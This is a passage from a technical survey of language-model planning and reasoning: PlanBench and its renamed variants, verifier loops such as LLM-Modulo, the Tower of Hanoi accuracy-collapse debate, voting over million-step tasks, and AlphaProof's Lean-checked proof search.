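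The main PlanBench test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, changes only the names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", stacking "overcome" and unstacking "feast". An empty hand becomes "harmony", and holding a block becomes "pain". Every problem keeps the same solutions, so a classical planner, which uses only the formal structure, does equally well on both versions.

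In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) ran these tests on o1-preview and o1-mini soon after OpenAI released the models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with no worked example in the prompt, along with the R1 scores from Kambhampati and colleagues' 2026 position paper.

| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, the best earlier model | 62.6 | 0.8 |
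| o1-mini | 56.6 | 19.1 |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 42.6 |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4 reached 4.3% on the Mystery version with one worked example in the prompt, the best result among the earlier models. The reasoning models did far better but also lost about half their accuracy when the names changed.

The Mystery problems had been public for two years, so they could have been in o1's training data. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore made another version with random strings as names, and o1-preview's score fell to 37.3%. They also changed the prompt format, so the new names may not account for the whole drop. In Logistics, a domain about delivering packages, o1-preview solved 94% of problems with ordinary names and 52% with random ones.

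Before o1 was released, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, interpreted the effect of renaming as a sign that language models retrieve approximate plans from memory instead of working them out. That is a plausible explanation for a fall from 62.6% to 0.8%. It fits o1-preview less well, because retrieval alone probably wouldn't solve a third of the problems with freshly invented names. Renaming could also hurt a model that does work out its plans, if familiar names help it keep track of the state.

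In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) measured the effect by giving Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without o1's kind of training, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with progressively more names replaced by meaningless ones. It solved 27 problems with the original names, 19 with half of them replaced, and 16 with all of them replaced. The model never refused to answer, and the additional failures were malformed actions or actions whose preconditions did not hold. The sample is small, but only the names changed between stages, so the problems' structure cannot explain the decline.

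### Longer plans, impossible goals and cost

Valmeekam and colleagues also wrote 110 harder Blocksworld problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. With the ordinary names, o1-preview solved 23.6% of them, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps.

They then made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding a fact to the goal that contradicted the rest of it. In 27% of these cases, o1-preview correctly stated that no plan existed. In 19% it returned an empty plan without explanation, and in 54% it wrote a full plan, which was necessarily wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues add that reasoning models can give false justifications for their answers to impossible problems, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

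With random names, o1-preview recognised only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. If half of a user's problems were impossible, such a declaration would be right only 58% of the time. With ordinary names, o1-preview rarely declared a problem impossible, but these declarations could be trusted because it never made one about a solvable problem.

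The reasoning models also cost much more to run. At 2024 prices, 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, the most expensive of the earlier models in the comparison. o1-preview took 40 seconds on an average Blocksworld problem. Fast Downward took 0.12 seconds on a personal computer and made no mistakes.

### Proposing, checking and proposing again

LLM-Modulo, the framework that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a language model to suggest plans and leaves the decision about their correctness to outside checkers. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

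1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. The system converts the plan into the checker's format, and the checker runs it.
3. If the plan passes, the system returns it to the user and stops.
4. If the plan fails, the system adds the checker's message to the next prompt, and the model proposes another plan.
5. If no plan passes within a fixed number of rounds, the system stops without an answer.

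The message can be a bare rejection, the first fault, or a list of every fault. Suppose that block C is on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The loop might then run like this:

| Round | Proposed plan | Checker's message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B | Step 3 fails: A is not clear |
| 2 | Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B | Goal not reached: B is not on C |
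| 3 | Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B | Plan accepted |

The checker finds faults in the first two plans, and the model has to work out the repairs. The first plan doesn't account for C being on top of A. The checker's message identifies step 3, but the best repair is at the start of the plan, because C has to move before B goes on top of it. The second plan moves C first, so every action can be carried out, but it puts A on B too early. The third plan has the right actions in the right order.

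The framework also allows several checkers at once. "Hard" checkers test correctness and must all approve a plan. "Soft" checkers judge matters such as style, and a language model could do this job. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repeated prompting, partly because a person who knows the answer may unintentionally steer the model towards it. Instead, people help write the rules once for each domain and may clarify the goal once for each problem.

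In the early tests with GPT-4, up to 15 rounds of messages from VAL raised the share of problems solved to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics. On the Mystery version, GPT-4 solved only about 10% of problems with this feedback, because it rarely proposed a plan close enough to correct to be worth repairing.

### o1 in the loop

Valmeekam and colleagues next put o1-preview in the loop, with at most ten rounds, on the hardest problems in their tests. These came from four tasks. Two were Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle from the Searchformer experiments, and graph colouring, in which each point in a network must be given a colour so that no two linked points match. The other two were planning travel itineraries that satisfy a list of constraints and planning trips through ten cities.

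| Problems | Solved alone (%) | Solved in the loop (%) | Rounds | Cost alone | Cost in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Blocksworld (110) | 23.6 | 98.2 | 7 | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban (55) | 12.7 | 43.6 | 7 | $43 | $203 |
| Graph colouring (50) | 64 | 94 | 10 | $27 | $56 |
| Travel planning (180) | 10 | 65 | 10 | $68 | $432 |
| Ten-city trips (200) | 4 | 15.5 | 4 | $131 | $535 |

The messages may have helped o1-preview repair its plans, or the gains may have come only from having more tries. The study has no run that resamples without messages, but we can roughly estimate what more tries alone would achieve. With an average success rate of 23.6%, seven independent tries would solve at most 85% of the hard Blocksworld problems, and fewer if some problems are harder than others. The loop solved 98.2%, so the messages or the record of failed attempts very probably helped. For Sokoban,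 the same limit is 61%, and the loop solved 43.6%, which more tries alone could explain.

The loop lowered the cost per solved problem from about $2.00 to $1.29 in hard Blocksworld but raised it from about $6.10 to $8.50 in Sokoban. The results also depend on the generator. With o1-mini, the same loop solved only 10% of the hard Blocksworld problems and one more Sokoban puzzle than o1-mini alone.

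Running a cheap model in a loop can still be better value on easier tasks. For calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini with up to 50 rounds solved 97% of the problems for $2.48, while a single pass of o1-mini solved 94% for $2.70.

### A model that checks its own plans

A model that could check its own answers would be convenient, especially for tasks without formal rules. Supporters of self-checking argue that checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested self-checking with GPT-4 on 100 problems of each kind, allowing up to 15 rounds. They compared it with a sound checker whose messages varied in detail, and with repeating the original prompt, without messages or earlier attempts, until the sound checker accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

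| Procedure | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Graph colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no checking | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 55 | 0 | 2 |
| Sound checker, "wrong" only | 60 | 10 | 38 |
| Sound checker, first fault | 87 | 8 | 37 |
| Sound checker, all faults | 83 | 6 | 34 |
| Same prompt, up to 15 tries | 68 | 9 | 40 |
| Same prompt, up to 25 tries | 72 | 14 | 44 |

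Self-checking reduced accuracy on two of these tasks because GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its correct answers. The system discarded those answers and continued until it ran out of rounds, often ending with a worse one. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid Mystery plans and 113 of 118 valid colourings.

GPT-4 judged plans better in ordinary Blocksworld, where it accepted 85% of valid plans and 19% of invalid ones. At those rates, if 40% of the proposed plans were valid, about 75% of the accepted plans would be valid. Checking its own plans raised GPT-4's planning accuracy from 40% to 55%.

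Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the checker's messages matters little and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. This fits the results for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, where repeating the prompt did about as well as the best messages or better, but not those for ordinary Blocksworld. There, GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when told the first fault in its plan, compared with 60% when told only that the plan was wrong and 68% when given the same number of tries without messages. GPT-4 may need a rough model of how a domain works before it can use a message about it.

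These results are for one model from before o1. *PlanBench* already included plan verification as a separate test. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) again proposes self-checking as a way to improve planning, and tests it on domains including Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld and Logistics. A better judge would reject fewer correct plans, but its approval, unlike VAL's, would still not guarantee that a plan is valid.

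### Writing a program instead of a plan

A language model can also write code that finds plans. In Thought of Search, which Katz and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model writes one function that lists the states reachable from a given state in one move, and another that tests whether a state satisfies the goal. An ordinary search algorithm then uses these functions to solve the problem. Once the code has been written and tested, it can be reused for any number of problems in the domain without calling the model again, whereas LLM-Modulo calls the model at least once for each problem.

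If the function in Thought of Search allows an illegal move, the search can produce wrong plans for every problem in the domain, so its results still need an independent check. But people can read and test a short function, and one correction fixes it for all later problems. In LLM-Modulo, a bad suggestion affects only one round because the rules come from outside the model.

A language model can also write the code that estimates the distance to the goal in a search such as A*, while a planner takes the legal moves from a PDDL file that the model cannot change. A poor estimate may slow the search but cannot make the planner return an invalid plan. For problems described in words, Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate the description into PDDL for a classical planner to solve, which would cost far less than using o1.

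### Frontier models against classical planners

Newer models have made it hard to defend the claim that language models cannot plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), later extended to models from 2026, compared several generations of language models with leading planners. It used 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, some far larger than those in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per task without tools, and VAL checked the resulting plan. A second version of the tasks replaced every name with a random string.

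| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Tasks solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, an older standard planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Some of the valid plans were hundreds of steps long, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729 steps. R1, which had solved 97% of the small PlanBench problems, solved 19 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks here, and three when the names in them were replaced with random ones. Its high PlanBench score was therefore a poor guide to its performance on larger problems.

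With all the names replaced by random ones, R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Gemini's smaller drop does not seem to be explained by its recognising the domains and drawing on what it had learned about them in training. In its traces, it regularly identified four of the domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure and never identified the other four, yet it had a net loss of seven tasks in each group of four.

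Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small given only one attempt per task, and it depends on the limits that Corrêa and colleagues set. The planners had one processor core, 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, while the language models ran on clusters of specialised chips. Gemini solved 44 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, against Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 tasks about planetary rovers, against 31. Running both systems and keeping any plan that VAL accepted would solve at least 279 of the 360 tasks.

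VAL only scored the answers in this comparison, so the results don't show whether its messages would help the newer models as they helped o1-preview. The test also accepted any valid plan, regardless of length. Classical planners still have a clear advantage when the user needs the shortest plan.

### What the guarantee covers

A sound plan checker ensures that any plan the system returns is valid, but the system may fail to return one. In Sokoban, the loop with o1-preview returned valid plans for 24 of 55 puzzles and nothing for the other 31. A user who needs a plan for every puzzle also has to know how often the loop finds one, which depends on the generator.

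A failed loop also does not show whether a plan exists. On an impossible problem, the loop rejects every proposal until the budget runs out, but the same can happen on a hard problem that has a solution. This is still better than using o1-preview alone, since the user never receives an invalid plan. But if o1-preview labels the goal impossible, VAL cannot confirm this, because VAL can only check plans. A classical planner that searches every reachable state can prove that no plan exists, if it has enough time and memory.

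An accepted plan can also fail if the description of the world is wrong. If the person who wrote the Blocksworld rules had forgotten that a block must be clear before the hand can pick it up, the checker would accept the first plan in the example above. A robot that followed it would try to lift A with two other blocks on top. Kambhampati and colleagues propose that language models help experts write the rules and that the experts review the result. This saves work, but if the experts miss an error, the checker will judge every plan by the faulty rules.

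Translating the model's answer for the checker can also introduce errors. o1-preview did not always follow the required format, so Valmeekam and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to translate its answers into PDDL before checking them with VAL. The guarantee applies to the translated plan, so if that differs from what o1-preview wrote, the user has to carry out the translation to rely on the guarantee.

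### What a rejection explains

A user can check a message such as "step 3 fails: A is not clear" more easily than most statements in a reasoning trace. They can follow the first two steps by hand and see that C is still on A, without having to trust the model or the checker.

The message identifies a fault in the plan but does not explain why the model proposed it. The message would be the same whether the model tracked C incorrectly, misread the starting state, or copied a familiar plan for another arrangement. It also does not identify the best repair or show that one exists. If it reports only the first fault, it leaves out any later ones.

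How much a user understands also depends on the names of actions and conditions. In Mystery Blocksworld, Stechly and colleagues used messages stating that "succumb" was invalid because "pain" was not true of the object. Such a message is as exact as one about an empty hand, and a reader can check it against the rules, but it doesn't help them picture what went wrong.

Valmeekam and colleagues could not see how o1-preview used the messages sent to it because its traces were hidden. They could see only each message and the plan that followed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces are visible, and in Blocksworld they often describe a simple strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks. A reader can compare that description with the plan, but a match would not prove that the description guided the model.

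## Tower of Hanoi and the dispute over accuracy collapse

A plan checker can judge a plan of any length, so researchers can use one to test how well a reasoning model performs as plans get longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, Apple, June 2025) did this with four puzzles. It reports that accuracy falls to zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and that the models write less as puzzles approach that size. Critics replied within weeks, and much of the dispute is about whether the models lacked a method for solving the puzzles or had one but could not carry it out without error.

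### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The player has to move the other $n-1$ disks out of the way before moving the largest, then move them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves.

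In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty cell, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle is a version of Blocksworld.

A simulator for each puzzle checked the model's moves as a plan checker would and recorded where the first error occurred. It scored the answers but gave the model no feedback. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model from the same family. They also tested o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

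On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes. At large sizes, every model scored zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

The traces grew longer as the puzzles got harder, until accuracy was close to zero. They then became shorter, although the models had plenty of their token limit left. The shortening was most pronounced in o3-mini and less so in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues also used the simulators to check the candidate solutions in Claude's traces. On easy puzzles, Claude often wrote a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles it found the correct solution late, and on the hardest puzzles it never found one.

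"The Illusion of Thinking" also reports a test in which the prompt included a solution algorithm. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes, which surprised the researchers because following a method should take much less work than finding one. For Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models' main difficulty was execution, since a model that lacked only the method should have improved. The evidence from Checker Jumping is weaker because the algorithm supplied there was a backtracking search that tries every legal move, so the model still had to find the right sequence of moves.

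### How small errors add up

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability $a$, independently of the others. One wrong move spoils the solution, so the chance of a perfect run is

$$a^{\,2^n-1}$$

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

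Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves can therefore usually solve the puzzle with 8 disks but rarely with 12, even though its accuracy per move is the same.

By the same formula, a small gain in accuracy allows much longer runs without a mistake. A model has an even chance of making no mistake over about $0.69/(1-a)$ moves, which is 69 moves at 99% accuracy and 690 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025), which measured how long models can execute a plan they have been given, drew attention to this effect. According to the summary in *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), that paper attributes the decline on long tasks to self-conditioning, meaning that a model's earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

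A constant error rate does not fit Apple's results, however. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 to 50, which suggests an error rate of about one in 45 moves. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves for 5 disks only half the time, but Claude solved that puzzle almost every time. Claude also failed before move 50 with 12 disks, although it could get past move 100 with 10. The error rate per move must therefore have depended on puzzle size. Self-conditioning can explain why errors multiply after the first, but it can explain the first wrong move in an answer only if the trace already contained mistakes.

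Unlucky sampling does not explain the collapse either. Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 at temperature zero, which makes it always choose its most probable token. It failed completely at 8 disks, where its success rate with ordinary sampling had been 18%.

### Objections and the tests that followed

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blames the collapse on the design of the experiments. Lawsen credits most of the comment's text to the model Claude Opus. One objection concerns output length. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes 82,000, which exceeds the output limit. Models sometimes broke off with a remark such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before the limit, and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they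 could write.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper. They also pointed out that the first wrong move came long before the end. Stopping early makes an answer incomplete, but it doesn't explain an error at move 40.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output length explains the collapse by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position it had reached. The model still struggled with about 8 disks or more. When two copies took turns, they struggled with 4 or more, mostly because they moved disks back and forth without breaking any rules. Output length may contribute to the collapse, but these results show it is not the only cause.

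Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct. Apple had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution. The simulator could not reveal the mistake, because it rejects every answer to an impossible puzzle. The revised version leaves these cases out, though it describes the problem as a change in the puzzle's structure. It adds that most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

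Even that failure was not universal. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the puzzles that used a boat for two, the size Apple had used for three pairs. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings but needs only a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and the pattern repeats. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. Solution length is therefore a poor guide to how hard a solution is to find, as Lawsen had argued.

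Lawsen's remaining test asked several models for a short computer program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The computer, not the model, then works out the 32,767 moves by running the program. The program is a standard textbook example, so a model could have reproduced it from memory. The test shows that the models can state the method, which is compatible with Apple's finding that they cannot reliably carry it out step by step. Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on code because they wanted to study whether models can carry out the steps themselves. The program is clearly the better answer for someone who only needs the list of moves.

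### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported a complete solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with one move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt.

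The system asked for each move several times, until one answer had $k$ more votes than any other. Voting of this kind works as a validator that compares the candidates with each other instead of with the rules. Suppose a single answer is right with probability $p$ and, as the worst case, all wrong answers agree. The vote then picks the right move with probability

$$q=\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

and the chance of $s$ correct moves in a row is $q^s$. With $p=0.999$ and a million moves, this is practically zero for $k=1$, 35% for $k=2$ and 99.9% for $k=3$. Each additional vote of lead makes a wrong decision about a thousand times rarer, so a small increase in $k$ can offset a huge increase in the number of moves.

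This works only if votes are frequent. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a complete solution for 20 disks would practically never be right, so there would almost never be a correct candidate to vote for. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that asking for 1,000 moves per call would cost roughly 2.7 times as much as asking for one, and asking for 10,000 would cost about 22,000 times as much. Both figures assume that accuracy per move stays the same in longer answers, which favors longer answers.

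The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but some were not. More moves than expected had wrong answers in both of the first two votes, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced this problem by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

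Meyerson and colleagues had to know a great deal in advance. They supplied the strategy and defined what counted as one step. The position and the previous move had to contain everything needed to choose the next move, and answers had to be short and exact enough for a program to match them. They also knew the correct move at every position, so they could measure the error rate beforehand and choose $k$. They state that they tested execution, and they leave getting models to break down an unfamiliar problem themselves to future work. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also divided the puzzle into short stretches, but they did not use voting, and their prompts closely followed Apple's originals, which give no strategy.

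### Moves that voting gets wrong

When the right move is in the minority, the formula for $q$ implies that requiring a larger lead makes the vote less likely to pick it, and one such move is enough to ruin the whole run. If a model gets a particular move right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time.

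Pushkin and Abbé gave models a rule for choosing each move and asked for one move at a time. In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, the models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. This happened with o4-mini starting at 12 checkers of each colour and with GPT-5.2 at 15. The models mostly had difficulty with different moves.

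The models usually chose the right move but then wrote the new position incorrectly, dropping or adding a checker in a long row of the same colour. Disks in Tower of Hanoi are numbered, which makes such slips less likely.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to have the model write eight moves ahead whenever its first votes disagree, and to include predictions that started from an earlier position. GPT-5.2 got one difficult move right 50% of the time when asked for it directly, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of runs with 13 checkers of each colour, a size at which voting on single moves failed. The method used about 5.6 million tokens per solution with 12 checkers, compared with 1.3 million for voting on single moves.

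A simulator would have caught these mistakes with much less computation, since a missing checker changes the length of the row. If a model is right 40% of the time and a sound verifier rejects every wrong position, the model needs two and a half tries on average. The study deliberately excluded outside tools, so it measures how well a model can correct itself without them.

### Constraints that were never in the problem

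Models can also fail on short problems because they add details that are not in the problem. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, tested this with graph colouring. Each prompt listed the links (edges) between eight points and asked whether four colours were enough to give linked points different colours. The study covered models from five developers, including R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini.

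In most wrong answers, the model labeled a solvable problem impossible, and its reasoning trace often included an edge that was not in the prompt. In one version of the test, R1 made this error 39 times, and 33 of those answers would have been correct if the invented edges had existed. The same was true of only 17 of the 143 such errors by Grok 3 Mini at low effort, so invented edges do not explain every model's errors.

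Since traces can be unfaithful, Heyman and Zylberberg also looked for evidence that did not depend on them. With the points numbered from 0 to 7, models most often invented the edge between 6 and 7. They therefore built solvable problems that lacked this edge and would become impossible if it were added. Error rates rose for almost all the models, which supports the explanation found in the traces. Here, reading the traces gave a correct clue about the cause of a mistake, and a reader can check such a clue by comparing the trace with the prompt.

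More computation reduced the errors sharply. At its high setting, o3-mini made no mistakes on the eight-point problems in their mathematical form. It made two mistakes in 2,500 attempts when the same problems were about friends choosing shirts. Its error rate was higher on 12-point problems but did not exceed a few percent.

As with plans, a checker that tests solutions can't assess a claim that none exists. For a graph with eight points and four colours, a program can check that claim by trying all 65,536 colourings, but this is impractical for much larger graphs.

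### Newer models and harder tests

In July 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called Apple's results "wrong" in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* and attributed them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He added that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". The article gives no puzzle sizes or scores to support this, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Pushkin and Abbé's experiments do not contradict him, because they ran GPT-5.2, an earlier model, at low effort.

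Kambhampati offers another interpretation in the same article. He thinks Apple found the limit on how many steps the models' training had prepared them to follow, and that newer models have pushed this limit further, probably without learning the underlying algorithm in most cases. Both accounts predict that newer models will solve larger puzzles. To tell them apart, researchers would have to keep increasing the puzzle size, without letting the models run code, and see whether accuracy collapses again.

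Scores on hard benchmarks have risen. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best model solved about 5% of the original problems in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI. It is no longer plausible that reasoning models fail at everything beyond a modest level of difficulty.

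This kind of score averages results over separate problems, so it is a poor guide to performance on long chains of dependent steps. If a system completes each step of a task with 97.6% reliability and failures are independent, it has only about an even chance of completing 28 steps without an error.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, show how much can depend on the software around a model. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the standard set-up the foundation uses to compare models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a set-up that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model sees as it works. The two scores do not show which of those features made the difference, but predicting how reliably Astra will do a long task requires knowing which set-up it will run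 in.

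## AlphaProof and search checked by a proof assistant

One wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof, just as one wrong move invalidates a Tower of Hanoi solution. If the proof is in a formal language, a program can check each step as soon as the model writes it, so a search can drop a bad step before building on it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs this way, using the proof assistant Lean as its checker. Lean also supplied the step labels for *LeanPRM*.

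### A short proof in Lean

To prove a theorem in Lean, the user states it formally and then gives commands called tactics. At every point, Lean shows the facts available and the goals, which are the statements that still need a proof. Each tactic changes the goals, and the proof is finished when none are left. This is a proof that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
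  intro h
  constructor
  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

| Tactic | What it does | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |
| intro h | Assumes P ∧ Q and calls this fact h | Q ∧ P |
| constructor | Splits the "and" into two goals | Q, then P |
| exact h.right | Proves Q from the second half of h | P |
| exact h.left | Proves P from the first half of h | None |

If the third tactic had been "exact h.left", Lean would have rejected it, because h.left is a proof of P and the current goal is Q.

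While the tactics run, Lean builds a proof term. Lean treats every statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type of natural numbers. In this example, the term is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. A small program called the kernel then checks that the finished term has the right type. Tactics can be long and complicated, but because of this check, a bug in one cannot make a false theorem pass.

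Users still have to check for two loopholes. The word "sorry", a placeholder for unfinished work, closes any goal without a proof, and users can add new axioms. DeepMind therefore reran Lean on every complete AlphaProof proof and confirmed that each one relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### Training on 80 million statements

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof works. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current goals and facts, proposes tactics, and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. It first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from 300,000 examples of tactics in Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs.

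Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements. The translations did not have to be faithful to be useful for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

The system chose at random whether to attempt a proof or a disproof. It prioritized new problems and those it solved only some of the time, and it allowed more computation after failures. The network then trained on the successful proofs and disproofs, mixed with examples from Mathlib, but not on failed attempts. This loop took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and the translation took another 100,000.

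### Searching with a checker at every step

AlphaProof uses a tree search related to rStar-Math's, but each node is a Lean proof state and each branch is a tactic. Lean runs every proposed tactic, and the search discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. The network's estimate takes the place of a rollout to a final answer. From state $s$, the search picks the tactic $a$ with the highest value of

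$$Q(s,a)+c(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the network gives to the tactic, $N$ counts earlier visits, and $c$ and $\tau$ control how widely the search explores. The first term is $Q=\gamma^{T-1}$, where $T$ is the estimated number of tactics left and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a proof that needs one more tactic scores 1, and one that needs ten more scores 0.39.

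Some tactics, such as "constructor" above, split a goal into several that must all be proved. The search first tries the goal that looks hardest, since work on the others is wasted if that one fails. If two goals take three and eight tactics to prove, the split counts as eight tactics, not eleven, which rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

The network's estimates can be as wrong as rStar-Math's step scores. Like a planner's bad distance estimate, a bad estimate here can waste time or make the search miss a proof, but it cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof.

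For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on the problem at hand. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. AlphaProof then repeats its reinforcement learning on these variants and the original problem, which produces a network specialised for that problem. Nobody needs to know the answers in advance because Lean supplies the reward. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. People translated all the problem statements into Lean.

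| Computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems (258) | Putnam problems, university level (189) |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The last row uses a thousand times as much computation as the second. The table has no result for search alone with that much computation, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the variants. With the most computation, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the Olympiad problems in algebra and number theory, but only a fifth of those in combinatorics.

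### The 2024 Olympiad

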